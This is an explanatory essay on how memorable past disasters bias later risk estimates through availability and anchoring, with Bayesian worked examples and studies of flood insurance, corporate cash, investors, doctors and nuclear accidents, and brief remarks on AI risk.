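# How Past Disasters Shape Later Judgments of Risk, Including the Risks of AI

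## Availability, anchoring and the idea of a reference disaster

People and institutions usually judge a new risk by comparing it with something that has already gone wrong. A *reference disaster* is a past catastrophe that people use as the standard example when they judge a later risk. Chernobyl has served as one for nuclear power and the 2008 financial crisis for banking, and Chernobyl now also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Psychologists have studied the habits of mind behind this since the early 1970s. Their experiments partly explain how one memorable event can distort later estimates, though a few of the best-known results are weaker than their fame suggests.

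In the 1990s Europe had a series of food-safety crises, most notably over BSE, or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease of cattle that people could catch by eating infected beef. About a hundred people died. Europeans were also forming their views of genetically modified (GM) foods, which have no biological connection with BSE. The political scientist David Vogel argued in 2003 that the regulators' failure over BSE nonetheless did much to shape how the public saw GM foods. Drawing on Vogel's account, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2006) that a few vivid incidents of this kind explain much of the difference between European and American attitudes to risk. He offered this as a hypothesis, since nobody had the cross-country survey data to test it.

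BSE was real evidence about European regulators, so a shopper who trusted them less afterwards had some reason to doubt their assurances about GM crops too. But it was not evidence about whether the crops themselves were harmful. Two more terms help separate these questions. *Miscalibration* is a gap between the risk people estimate and the risk the evidence supports. A *threat model* is a stated account of who or what could cause harm, by which steps, and how badly. For BSE, the steps ran from contaminated cattle feed to sick cattle to people who ate beef. A threat model for a GM crop would need different steps, perhaps an allergen reaching consumers who do not expect it, and knowing about cattle feed would not help identify them.

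### Availability

The *availability heuristic* is the practice of judging how likely or frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and noted that it usually works, because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads people when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

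In their best-known test, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of the consonants K, L, N, R and V appears more often as the first or the third letter of words in ordinary English text, and by what ratio. They excluded words of fewer than three letters. All five consonants are more common in third place, K by about two to one. Yet 105 participants chose the first position for most of the letters, while 47 chose the third, and the median estimate for every letter was two to one in favour of the first. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people can easily search their memory for words that begin with K but can hardly search it for words with K in the middle. Paying participants for accuracy in another version of the task made no difference.

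Nearly every textbook of cognitive psychology cites this experiment, but when Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, looked for published replications, they found only a one-page article. They also discussed an earlier objection to the choice of letters. Of the 20 English consonants, 12 are more common in first position, but the five letters in the experiment were all exceptions, so a participant who knew only the general pattern would have misjudged all of them. Their own studies used a wider set of letters and asked Germans to compare first and second positions. To measure how easily words came to mind, they first gave people ten seconds to write down words with a given letter in one position or the other. On average, about 60 per cent of the words had the letter in first position. If people had judged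 frequency by ease of recall, they would have favoured the first position for every letter. Instead, their judgments generally followed the true proportions, though they overestimated low values and underestimated high ones. The studies did not replicate the original exactly, because the language and positions differed, but the letter experiment now serves better as an illustration of availability than as proof of it.

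Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes another experiment, in which people listened to a list of well-known men and women and then judged which sex had more names on it. Whichever sex had the more famous names, listeners wrongly thought it had more of them. An experiment by Sherman and colleagues, which Sunstein recounts, is closer to disasters because it asked people to judge something that had not yet happened to them. Students read about an illness spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused muscle aches, low energy and bad headaches, and others that it caused an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. All of them imagined three weeks of the illness, wrote a description, and then rated their own chance of catching it. Students who read about the first set of symptoms, which were easier to imagine, gave markedly higher ratings.

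### Anchoring

*Anchoring* is the tendency to adjust too little from a starting value when making an estimate. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in their 1974 article with a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100. They spun the wheel in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then had them move up or down from that number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group that started from 10 and 45 per cent in the group that started from 65. Participants had seen the number come from a wheel and had no reason to think it was relevant, yet rewarding them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

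Unlike a spin of the wheel, a remembered catastrophe carries some information. Two other findings in the article are more relevant to disasters because the starting point comes from the problem itself. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated, and both groups fell far short of a quantity that grows faster at every step.

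Anchoring may lead people to underestimate the risk in systems that fail if any one part fails. In one experiment, people could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag with 10 per cent red marbles, putting the marble back after each draw. The chance of winning was 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent, but most people preferred to bet on a single draw with a 50 per cent chance. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people started from the 10 per cent chance on one draw and did not move far enough from it. They pointed out that a nuclear reactor can also fail if any one of its essential parts fails. As an invented example, if a machine has 100 essential parts, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Someone who starts from the 1 per cent figure will probably give an estimate well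 below that.

Anchoring also narrows people's idea of what could happen. Researchers have asked people to estimate many quantities by giving a range wide enough that the true value should fall outside it only 2 per cent of the time. It fell outside about 30 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this at least partly to people starting from their best guess and adjusting too little in each direction. An official who derives a worst case by adding something to the last accident is doing much the same thing.

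### Both effects in estimates of causes of death

A study of everyday dangers shows both availability and anchoring. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 74 people, recruited through the University of Oregon's campus newspaper, to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor-vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were roughly correct. The table gives some of the results as geometric means, which reduce the influence of extreme answers.

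| Cause of death | Deaths per year from official statistics | Estimate by the group told of 50,000 road deaths | Estimate by the group told of 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 | 627 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

Participants overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, almost regardless of the cause. The researchers fitted a curve to account for this general tendency. Estimates for tornadoes, floods, homicide and accidents were above the curve, while those for asthma, diabetes, stroke and heart disease were below it. So "overestimated" here often means overestimated relative to other causes. For example, both groups put homicide deaths well below the true number, but they thought homicide killed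 well over three times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes actually killed twice as many as homicide.

The figure that participants received at the start had a separate effect. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which Lichtenstein and colleagues said "may be due to" anchoring. Their caution was reasonable, since people can use a true death toll, unlike a number from a spun wheel, to judge the scale of the other answers. The two groups' estimates correlated at 0.98 (on a logarithmic scale). The starting figure raised or lowered the estimates overall but barely changed the order of the causes, so whatever made floods seem a more common cause of death than asthma affected both groups.

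Lichtenstein and colleagues thought that newspapers contributed to people's misjudgments of how common different causes of death are. Over 184 days, their local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, though suicide was the more common cause of death. They also told a new group that publicity and vivid memories distort such estimates and asked them to correct for this, but the warning had no effect. In a second attempt, they showed people earlier wrong answers and asked them to do better. People who also heard the explanation improved on 53.8 per cent of answers, compared with 52.4 per cent for those who did not.

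The 1978 study never statistically tested the lesson that writers drew from it for decades, that the media exaggerate dramatic deaths and the public follows. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed this out and tested the claim on the original American data and two later data sets, from Germany and Switzerland, that used the same causes of death. The media over-reported dramatic causes in all three, but people overestimated them, relative to undramatic ones, only in the American data. The combined results were about seven times more likely if dramatic and undramatic causes did not differ in how much people overestimated them than if they did. People's estimates were instead predicted by how many cases they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances.

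This is a serious correction, because almost everyone knows a reference disaster through the media. It doesn't refute availability itself, since cases among one's acquaintances also come to mind, but people evidently discount some of what they can recall. It is less clear how far the correction applies to catastrophes. Most adults know someone who has had a stroke and can weigh that knowledge against the news. Hardly anyone knows a person who lived through a reactor meltdown, so for reference disasters people lack the steadier source that Pachur found them using. He also limits his conclusion to judgments of frequency, so media coverage may still set the political agenda or make people more worried. Public discussion can even make a danger seem more plausible each time it is repeated, which prompts more discussion. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) calls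 this process an availability cascade.

### Availability, anchoring, fear and analogy

Availability concerns which event comes to mind, while anchoring concerns the size or scenario from which an estimate starts. The experiments establish anchoring for numbers. Extending it to whole scenarios goes beyond that evidence, though Tversky and Kahneman suggested that once people have produced a compelling scenario, they find it harder to think of others.

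After a river floods a town to a depth of three metres, availability should raise residents' estimates of how likely another flood is in the next few years, perhaps above what the river's history supports. Insurance sales fit this pattern. Sunstein notes that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance when there has been no recent flood, and that purchases of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake and then decline steadily as memories fade. Anchoring, meanwhile, should keep residents' estimates of the worst possible flood near three metres. The same person can therefore overestimate how often floods will happen and underestimate how deep they could be, buying insurance for the first time but raising the house only enough to have stayed dry in the last flood.

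In 1962 the geographer Robert Kates wrote that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. Tversky and Kahneman quote this passage and treat it as an example of availability, because people cannot easily imagine a flood unlike any they have seen. Anchoring would predict much the same limit on the size of the worst flood people expect, but the two explanations should differ in what they predict over time. Availability implies that the flood will seem less likely to recur as the memory fades. With anchoring, people who never saw the flood can still use a three-metre mark painted on the town hall to decide how high to build the flood wall.

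Fear is a separate influence, since it can distort how people respond to a probability even when they are told the number. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people read a vivid description of the cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water and said what they would pay to remove it. The amount did not change when the risk varied tenfold. In a second experiment, people wanted the same sum for accepting a painful but harmless electric shock whether its chance was 1 per cent or 100 per cent. Misjudged frequency cannot explain these results. Availability can also bias judgments that involve no fear, such as estimates of how often words begin with the letter K. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) likewise distinguished these biases from wishful thinking and other motives in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, a conference draft of the article they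 published the next year. They added that experts are prone to the biases too when they judge by intuition.

Reasoning by analogy is a deliberate argument, which others can check, that two cases share a relevant feature and that what happened in one is therefore a guide to the other. An engineer who argues that two reactors have the same faulty valve may be making an excellent analogy, even if an accident brought the valve to mind. The danger lies in how people pick the cases. Tversky and Kahneman imagine a clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide, remembers past patients who did, and sees a resemblance. The resemblance may be real, but most depressed patients never attempt suicide, and the clinician does not remember those patients. To estimate the probability, the clinician would have to count both the similar patients who attempted suicide and those who did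 not.

### Three errors

A disaster is also evidence, so people who ignored it would misjudge risk as well. Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, determines how far a disaster should move an estimate. A reference disaster distorts judgment when it leads people to revise an estimate too far or to revise the wrong one.

The most familiar error after a disaster is to overestimate the chance of another like it, because the one that happened is easy to picture.

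People can also underestimate dangers that are worse than the last disaster or different from it. They may treat that disaster as the worst that can happen, as the flood-plain managers did, or leave another kind of danger out of their estimate. The 1974 article notes that people may grossly underestimate the risk of an undertaking when some of its dangers are hard to conceive of or don't come to mind. This error can occur together with the first, as it does in the flooded town.

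The remaining error is preparing for the wrong event, which can happen even when the total level of concern is right. Suppose the evidence supports a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident in some industry over the next decade, made up of 1 per cent for a repeat of the last accident and 2 per cent for accidents of other kinds. A regulator puts the repeat at 2.5 per cent and everything else at 0.5 per cent. The total is still 3 per cent, but if the safety budget follows these estimates, five-sixths of the money goes to a third of the risk. Asking the regulator's staff how worried they were would not reveal the mistake. To find it, someone would have to check each safety measure against a threat model to see which accident it would stop, and at which step.

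## How much a disaster should change a risk estimate, and how much it does

Anyone who says that people overreacted to a disaster needs some idea of how much they should have reacted. Bayesian updating provides a standard, based on what people believed about the accident rate beforehand (the prior) and how much activity the accident record covers. Researchers have compared homeowners, company managers, investors and doctors with this standard, or with something close to it. Many of them departed from it, but since even a strong reaction can be correct, the evidence was often how quickly they calmed down.

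### How far an estimate should move

Suppose that reactors of a certain kind have accidents independently of one another, at a constant average rate that nobody knows. The prior is then a spread of possible rates, some more plausible than others. Statisticians often describe the spread with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/*b*. Its advantage is that updating becomes simple arithmetic. After some operating experience, the new estimate of the rate is

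(*a* + accidents) / (*b* + exposure)

*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which an accident could have occurred, measured here in reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The formula cannot be used without it, and one difficulty with lists of AI incidents is that they omit it. The prior works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years, and *b* is larger for someone with more experience.

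In a hypothetical case, one regulator oversees an old reactor design and another oversees a new one. Both initially estimate 1 accident in 20,000 reactor-years, then see 1 accident in 500 reactor-years.

| | Regulator of the old design | Regulator of the new design |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | *a* = 1, *b* = 20,000 | *a* = 0.05, *b* = 1,000 |
| Estimate before the accident | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
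| Chance, as judged before the accident, that the true rate is above 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion | About 1 in 90 |
| Calculation after the accident | (1 + 1) / (20,000 + 500) | (0.05 + 1) / (1,000 + 500) |
| Estimate after the accident | 1 in 10,250 | About 1 in 1,430 |
| Estimate after 5,000 more reactor-years with no accident | 1 in 12,750 | About 1 in 6,190 |

The accident roughly doubles the estimate for the old design and multiplies the estimate for the new one by 14, although both regulators applied the same rule to the same evidence. The estimates change by different amounts because the regulator of the old design was surer beforehand. The new design's *a*, a twentieth of an accident, and its *b* represent engineers' calculations rather than observations. The engineers concluded that the design is probably very safe, but with enough doubt to leave about a 1 per cent chance that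 it is dangerous. The accident makes that possibility much more likely, whereas the regulator of the old design had almost ruled out the possibility that its design was dangerous.

A revised estimate of 1 in 1,430 would have been correct for the new design but about seven times too high for the old one. So a large reaction is not necessarily a bias, especially when the technology is new and its record is short. Both regulators would have been wrong to leave the estimate at 1 in 20,000 or to adopt the raw figure of 1 in 500, which ignores everything they knew before.

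Concern should also fade slowly. If there are no more accidents, each regulator's estimate returns to 1 in 20,000 only after a total exposure of 20,000 reactor-years, including the 500 in which the accident happened. This holds for any *a* and *b* with the same starting estimate, because (*a* + 1)/(*b* + exposure) equals *a*/*b* exactly when the exposure is *b*/*a*. An industry with 100 reactors would need another 195 years without an accident to reach that total. People who are alarmed by a rare event but have forgotten about it two years later are therefore hard to describe as following this rule, whatever they believed at the start.

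### Accidents that reveal a new mechanism

The formula only counts accidents and applies the same risk to every reactor-year. But engineers who take a damaged reactor apart may learn how the accident happened, which can change the model as well as the estimated rate.

Suppose the regulator of the old design had instead been sure of a rate of 1 in 20,000 unless the reactors shared a hidden fault, which would cause an accident every 500 reactor-years on average. The regulator gave the fault a 1 per cent chance, which made the overall estimate about 1 in 14,400. One accident in 500 reactor-years raises the chance of a fault to about 13 per cent and the overall estimate to about 1 in 3,250. Investigators then open the reactor, and either result moves the estimate further than the accident did. If they find the fault, the estimate rises to 1 in 500 for every reactor that has it, until someone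 repairs them. If they rule it out, the estimate returns to 1 in 20,000.

In this example, the regulator had at least thought of the fault. If an accident happens in a way that nobody had listed, the threat model was incomplete, and the regulator has some reason to wonder what else is missing from it. There is no standard formula for how much to worry about that, so a strong reaction to a real surprise may be justified but hard to check. By contrast, a hurricane on a coast that has had hurricanes for centuries doesn't reveal a new way for things to go wrong. Most of the field studies concern familiar hazards like this, which makes it easier to judge whether people overreacted.

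### Floods, hurricanes and stock markets

Researchers can't see anyone's *a* and *b*, so they can rarely learn much from the size of a reaction. Instead, they look at how long the reaction lasts and whether people respond most to the events that are most informative about their own risk.

American flood insurance is a good place to measure how much a disaster changes people's estimates of risk. Ordinary home insurance excludes floods, so homeowners must decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. The federal government sets the price and does not raise it for a home that has flooded. Homeowners can also look up detailed flood maps, and most communities have decades of flood records. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2014) used data on 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007. It compared the number of policies per person in each flooded community with the number in the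 year before the flood, allowing for trends in the same state. Policies per person rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood and were 9 per cent above the pre-flood level a year later. They then fell steadily, and after nine years the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When another flood hit the same community, the pattern repeated.

Suppose two towns have identical 40-year flood records, except that one has just had one more flood. Bayesian updating on the full record, ignoring the prior, would put that town's yearly chance of a flood 1/40, or 2.5 percentage points, above the other's. If both towns have the same number of floods over the next nine years, the gap should shrink only to 1/49, or about 2 points. Gallagher ran a more careful version of this calculation, using a close relative of the gamma formula and each county's floods since 1958. It generally predicted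 a smaller jump and a slower decline than he saw in the insurance data. Versions that gave older floods less weight fitted the data better.

Availability would predict that, but migration could also explain it, since a family that arrived last year may know nothing of a flood ten years ago. On average, about 5.5 per cent of a county's residents were new each year. When Gallagher assumed that people counted only the floods since their arrival, many versions of the model fitted the data without assuming that anyone forgot. The direct evidence on migration is mixed. Insurance fell back faster in growing communities than in shrinking ones, as it would if newcomers were responsible, but counties where more people moved in did not differ significantly from the rest. Gallagher concluded that the pattern was consistent with availability but did not claim to have proved it. In a 2014 article for the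 London School of Economics, he contrasted it with a study of a cancer cluster, in which ordinary Bayesian updating did fit how people responded. All the cancer cases had occurred within three years, whereas floods are spread over decades, and homeowners seem less able to use information from long ago.

His evidence from television is harder to explain by missing information. Local television markets in the United States cover large areas. The Minneapolis market, for instance, stretches more than 400 miles from north to south. In markets with a large flood, local stations ran more than three times as many stories about large floods as stations elsewhere. When a community flooded, others in the same television market that had not flooded increased their insurance by about a third as much. The effect lasted six years and was no weaker far from the water. If homeowners were learning about local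 risk, they should have responded more when the flooded county was the one whose flood history most resembled their own. The estimated response was instead slightly higher for other counties, though the difference was not statistically significant.

This is a better test of a reference disaster than the spike in flooded towns, because these homeowners had only seen the event on television. It also complicates Pachur's finding that people's estimates of common causes of death follow the cases they know personally rather than media coverage. Where few people have recent experience of a hazard, television apparently does influence them, at least enough to buy insurance.

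Company managers' concern about hurricanes appears to rise after one strikes nearby and then fade, even though their advisers, committees and incentive to get risk right ought to help them do better. *Do managers overreact to salient risks?* (Dessaint and Matray, 2017) compared the cash reserves of undamaged American firms near a hurricane disaster zone with those of firms further away. Cash helps a firm absorb sudden losses, so managers who fear a hurricane have a reason to hold more of it. The nearby firms increased their cash by 1.1 per cent of total assets, about $15 million on average. They built it up over the first year after the hurricane and ran it back down over the next. Their managers also became more likely to mention hurricanes in official filings, and this too wore off within two years.

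New information is a poor explanation for this behavior. Hurricanes have hit the US mainland about twice a year since 1850, with no clear trend, and Dessaint and Matray found that a hurricane in a region did not make another one there any more likely. Any managers who had never thought about hurricanes until one came close should have kept the extra cash, because they would still have known about the danger later. Managers who already knew of the danger and were unsure only of its probability should have lowered their estimates very slowly, over far longer than 21 months without a hurricane. Firms also increased their cash after the first and second nearby hurricanes but not after later ones. That could mean that managers had learned all they needed to from the first two, but this is less convincing because they had spent the reserve in between.

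A nearby hurricane could also disrupt local business, which would be a sensible reason to hold cash. To check for this, Dessaint and Matray looked at firms vulnerable to hurricanes but far from the one that had struck, such as firms on the East Coast after a hurricane in Louisiana. They also looked at American firms in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. Both groups increased their cash holdings, even though an earthquake on another continent seems to give a Californian firm no information about its own earthquake risk.

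Firms hit by a hurricane lost about $14 million of market value on average, and neighbouring firms had only a 6 per cent chance of a major hurricane. Dessaint and Matray point out that managers at the neighbouring firms nevertheless set aside nearly the whole possible loss. This comparison somewhat overstates the managers' error, because a firm that holds $15 million in cash still has the money, and the cost is only what it could have earned elsewhere. Still, investors seem to have regarded the extra cash as wasteful, since the market valued each additional dollar at these firms less after the hurricane.

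Investors can react for much longer. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Malmendier and Nagel used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 to test whether people who had lived through poor stock-market returns later avoided shares. According to a 2009 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), they measured each household's experience as a weighted average of the returns it had lived through. People with worse experiences were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Those who did own shares put less of their savings into them, and they expected lower future returns. People who had experienced poor bond returns likewise owned fewer bonds.

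The study compared households in the same year, adjusting for age and other characteristics. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old in 1980 could look up the same history of share prices, so differences in public information cannot explain why one was more pessimistic than the other. In their 2009 working paper, Malmendier and Nagel noted that relatively few young households held shares in the early 1980s, after the disappointing 1970s, while young investors entered the market in large numbers in the late 1990s, after several good years. The young resemble the regulator of the new design because a few bad years make up much of what they have seen. Relying so heavily on those years would make sense for someone with no other source, but these investors could also look up how shares had performed before then.

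Recent returns mattered most, but returns early in life still had an influence several decades later. That influence lasted much longer than the effects found in the studies of flood insurance and corporate cash, though the studies measure different things. Someone who lived through the Depression might expect the same future returns as everyone else but dislike risk more. The pessimism about future returns suggests that beliefs played a part, but it does not show how much of the effect came from them. People who give weight to returns from decades ago can still misjudge risk, because returns from before they were born are also evidence.

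### Doctors after a bad outcome

Medical records let researchers follow the same person case by case, before and after an event. Doctors are also experts who can consult evidence from thousands of patients, so one more case should usually change their estimates very little.

Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots, but it can also cause serious bleeding. In *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) identified 530 doctors in Ontario who had a patient on warfarin admitted to hospital with a major bleed. They compared the last other patient with atrial fibrillation whom each doctor treated in the 90 days before the bleed with the first whom the doctor treated in the 90 days after it. The share who received warfarin fell from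 48.5 to 41.9 per cent, and the odds of receiving it were 21 per cent lower after adjustment for the patients' medical risks. The odds were 40 per cent lower among patients treated three to six months after the bleed, and still 28 per cent lower among those treated nine months to a year after it. The doctors did not change how often they prescribed ACE inhibitors, another common heart drug, so they had not become more cautious about drugs in general.

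Because the effect lasted, it could reflect learning. A bleed might teach a doctor, for example, that the local clinic monitors doses badly. But the danger of bleeding on warfarin was already well known, and clinical trials had established that the drug prevents strokes. Over 90 per cent of the patients in the comparison were at high risk of stroke. Only 30 to 60 per cent of suitable patients were taking warfarin to begin with, so by prescribing it less, the doctors were moving further from what the evidence supported.

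They also seem to have learned from only one kind of mistake. Choudhry and colleagues found 704 doctors whose patient with atrial fibrillation had a stroke while *not* taking warfarin. These doctors did not prescribe significantly more of it afterwards. Availability does not explain this very well, because a stroke is memorable too. Choudhry and colleagues suggested that doctors feel more regret when a treatment they gave does harm than when harm follows from withholding one. But the contrast is uncertain, because the study was large enough to detect only increases of about 30 per cent or more in the odds of a prescription. After six months the odds were 22 or 23 per cent higher, which could have been chance. Some doctors may also never have heard about the stroke.

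Other doctors respond to a complication only briefly. Keating, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) studied 30,704 American primary care doctors, 4,864 of whom had a patient with a serious bleed or perforation after a colonoscopy. Colonoscopies among these doctors' other patients fell by 2.1 per cent in the second quarter after the complication, then returned to the expected rate. A doctor who had revised their estimate of the procedure's risk would have had no reason to reverse that revision three months later.

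A remembered case can also lead doctors to order more tests. Pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually caused by a clot, is dangerous and easy to miss. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined 416,720 visits by patients who were short of breath, seen by 7,370 emergency doctors at 104 hospitals for American veterans. On average, the doctors tested 9 per cent of these patients for an embolism. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed one, that share rose by 1.4 percentage points, a relative rise of about 15 per cent. The effect was specific to the condition they had just seen, as they did not test more for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung, or order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism. Fear of lawsuits is an unlikely cause, because patients cannot sue these doctors for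 malpractice in civil court.

It is less clear whether the doctors were wrong. The later patients were no more likely to have an embolism, judging by their age, sex, race and recorded risk factors, so nothing known about them justified extra tests. But Ly could not determine whether the doctors had been testing too little before or were testing too much afterwards. The doctors averaged about 57 such visits each over the whole period, and about 1 visit in 80 ended in a diagnosis of embolism, so many of them would have seen one case or none. One diagnosis could be a useful reminder to a doctor with so little experience of the condition. The effect of a useful reminder should last longer than ten days, but Ly found no significant increase in any of the next five ten-day periods. However, the estimates for those periods were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first one. Over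 the full 60 days, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before, so the data do not establish the usual account of this study, that the effect vanishes after ten days.

The strongest medical evidence against learning comes from a study of childbirth that the health economist Manasvini Singh published in *Science* in 2021. According to UMass Amherst, her university, she analysed 86,345 deliveries by 231 doctors at two hospitals over 21 years. When a vaginal delivery had complications, the doctor was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more likely to switch to a caesarean for the next patient, depending on the statistical model. After a complicated caesarean, the doctor was 0.6 to 2.4 points more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery.

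These are small changes, but the next patient is a different woman, and her treatment should not depend on the previous birth. In *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, a commentary on the study, Li and Colby (2021) accept that switching would make sense if the two patients were very alike, since the first birth would then be a guide to the second. Consecutive patients are rarely that similar. Only complications in the most recent delivery had an effect, while those two, three or four patients earlier had none. The effect also disappeared if more than 72 hours separated the two births. No reasonable prior would justify giving the last birth a large weight and the one before it none, or treating a complication as uninformative after 72 hours.

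The earlier *What Passed Is Past?* (Singh, 2019) used data from one hospital and simulated a rational obstetrician who learned from published medical evidence. Singh concluded that the real doctors' switching could not be purely Bayesian. She also found that among the worst-performing doctors, frequent switching was associated with improvement over time, which would fit trial and error that hurts individual patients but eventually teaches the doctor something. Li and Colby, however, report that in the 2021 results more experienced doctors switched more often, and doctors who relied more on the rule had worse outcomes over time.

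Lawsuits allow a test that the other medical studies lack, because some hospitals are sued much more often than others. *Fear and Risk Perception* (Fang, Li and Xiang, 2025) combined insurance claims from a Chinese city with records of every malpractice suit. After a suit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, and their patients did worse. The doctors returned to their usual practice within eight weeks. They reacted about equally at hospitals with frequent and infrequent suits. Under the Bayesian formula, doctors at often-sued hospitals should hardly have reacted, because one more suit adds little to a long record. Doctors also reacted similarly whether the hospital won or lost, although a loss is stronger evidence of legal danger. These results are good evidence against learning, but not clean evidence of availability, because Fang and colleagues attribute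 much of the reaction to fear and other mental burdens.

### Is it sensible to rely on memorable events?

Some psychologists and economists would object that this standard is unfair because people could never meet it. People don't update a gamma distribution in their heads, data on rare events are scarce, and looking things up takes time. A striking event that someone remembers may be the best evidence they have. On this view, relying on availability is a reasonable way to cope with limited information and shouldn't be called a bias.

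This objection is partly right. With a new technology, a single accident may be most of the relevant record, and the regulator of the new design was correct to react strongly to it. The objection also applies to floods. Gallagher notes that if learning about past floods takes enough effort or money, ignoring them can be completely rational, and a newcomer who knows only of last year's flood will naturally give it a lot of weight. Similarly, a young investor who has not studied market history is using the history he or she has. An emergency doctor who has just seen a rare condition may have been testing for it too little before.

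If the true rate of accidents changes over time, old data mislead and people ought to discount them. Suppose someone gives each year's evidence 80 per cent of the weight of the following year's. However many years of data exist, the effective record is then only about five years long, so one event moves the estimate a lot. After nine years the event has about 13 per cent of its original weight. This would produce much the same rise and fall that Gallagher found. His flood data do not support such heavy discounting, because floods in one year did not predict floods in the next and the official maps had hardly changed since the 1980s. Discounting old accidents would be much easier to defend for a technology whose makers replace it every few months, though it would still matter whether the new version shares the old one's faults.

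People also respond to events that carry little or no information about their own risk, and neither scarce data nor a changing world explains this. Homeowners reacted to televised floods whether or not the flooded county resembled theirs. Managers in American earthquake zones stockpiled cash after earthquakes abroad. Obstetricians reacted to their previous patient's delivery but not to the one before it, which they could surely still remember. Those explanations don't fit the warfarin results very well either. Doctors with little information about the drug should learn from untreated strokes as well as from bleeds, unless they are partly trying to avoid blame or regret.

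The effort of looking things up is also a better excuse for some people than for others. A family that never reads its town's flood records may be avoiding an afternoon of tedious work. A large company can pay someone to read the hurricane records, and a doctor has treatment guidelines that already summarise the trials. The firms in Dessaint and Matray's study had the money and the motive to check, which makes it harder to assume that an institution will correct the judgment of the people inside it.

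Finally, a shortcut may lead people to do the right thing for a poor reason. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, Singh defends doctors who order an extra test after missing a diagnosis, because the test always improves the chance of catching the next case, whereas switching the method of delivery offers no such guarantee. Flood insurance may be similar. Economists generally think Americans buy too little of it, so complacency in other years may be a bigger mistake than rushing to buy just after a flood. Gallagher suggests that multi-year or automatically renewing contracts could keep homeowners insured after they forget why they signed up. He adds that most homeowners pay 30 to 40 per cent more than their expected losses, and that people who bought a policy because of news of a flood in a place quite unlike their own may not have needed it.

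## How one accident changes policy: nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

A government that closes its nuclear plants may live with the decision for decades. Three accidents have shaped such decisions. In March 1979 a stuck valve and misled operators caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which released little radiation and killed nobody. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. In March 2011 a tsunami overwhelmed the sea defences at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three reactors melted down.

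The rich democracies, which had built most of the world's reactors, almost stopped building them in the same period. American utilities had nearly stopped ordering new reactors before Three Mile Island, the first of the three accidents, so fear of another Chernobyl cannot fully explain the decline, though fear did lead several countries to close working reactors.

### How an accident becomes a reference disaster

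An accident's death toll is a poor guide to its political effect. In surveys that began in the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Some of the ratings rose and fell together. Slovic called one such cluster *dread*. It measured how far people saw a hazard as uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfair to those exposed. Another cluster measured how unknown a hazard seemed, for instance because its effects were invisible or took years to appear. Nuclear power scored near the top on both.

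Slovic also described an event's *signal value*, meaning how much it seems to reveal about what may happen next. A train crash that kills dozens has little signal value because people think they already understand trains, but Three Mile Island had a lot because it suggested that the experts did not fully understand their reactors.

A strong reaction to an event with high signal value can be correct, as it was for the regulator of the new design. An accident should change other countries' risk estimates more if their reactors are similar to the one that failed. Only the Soviet Union and its allies used the Chernobyl design, which lacked the strong containment building of most Western plants. The accident was therefore weak evidence about French reactors, though it might still have been a reason to examine their operators and regulators more closely.

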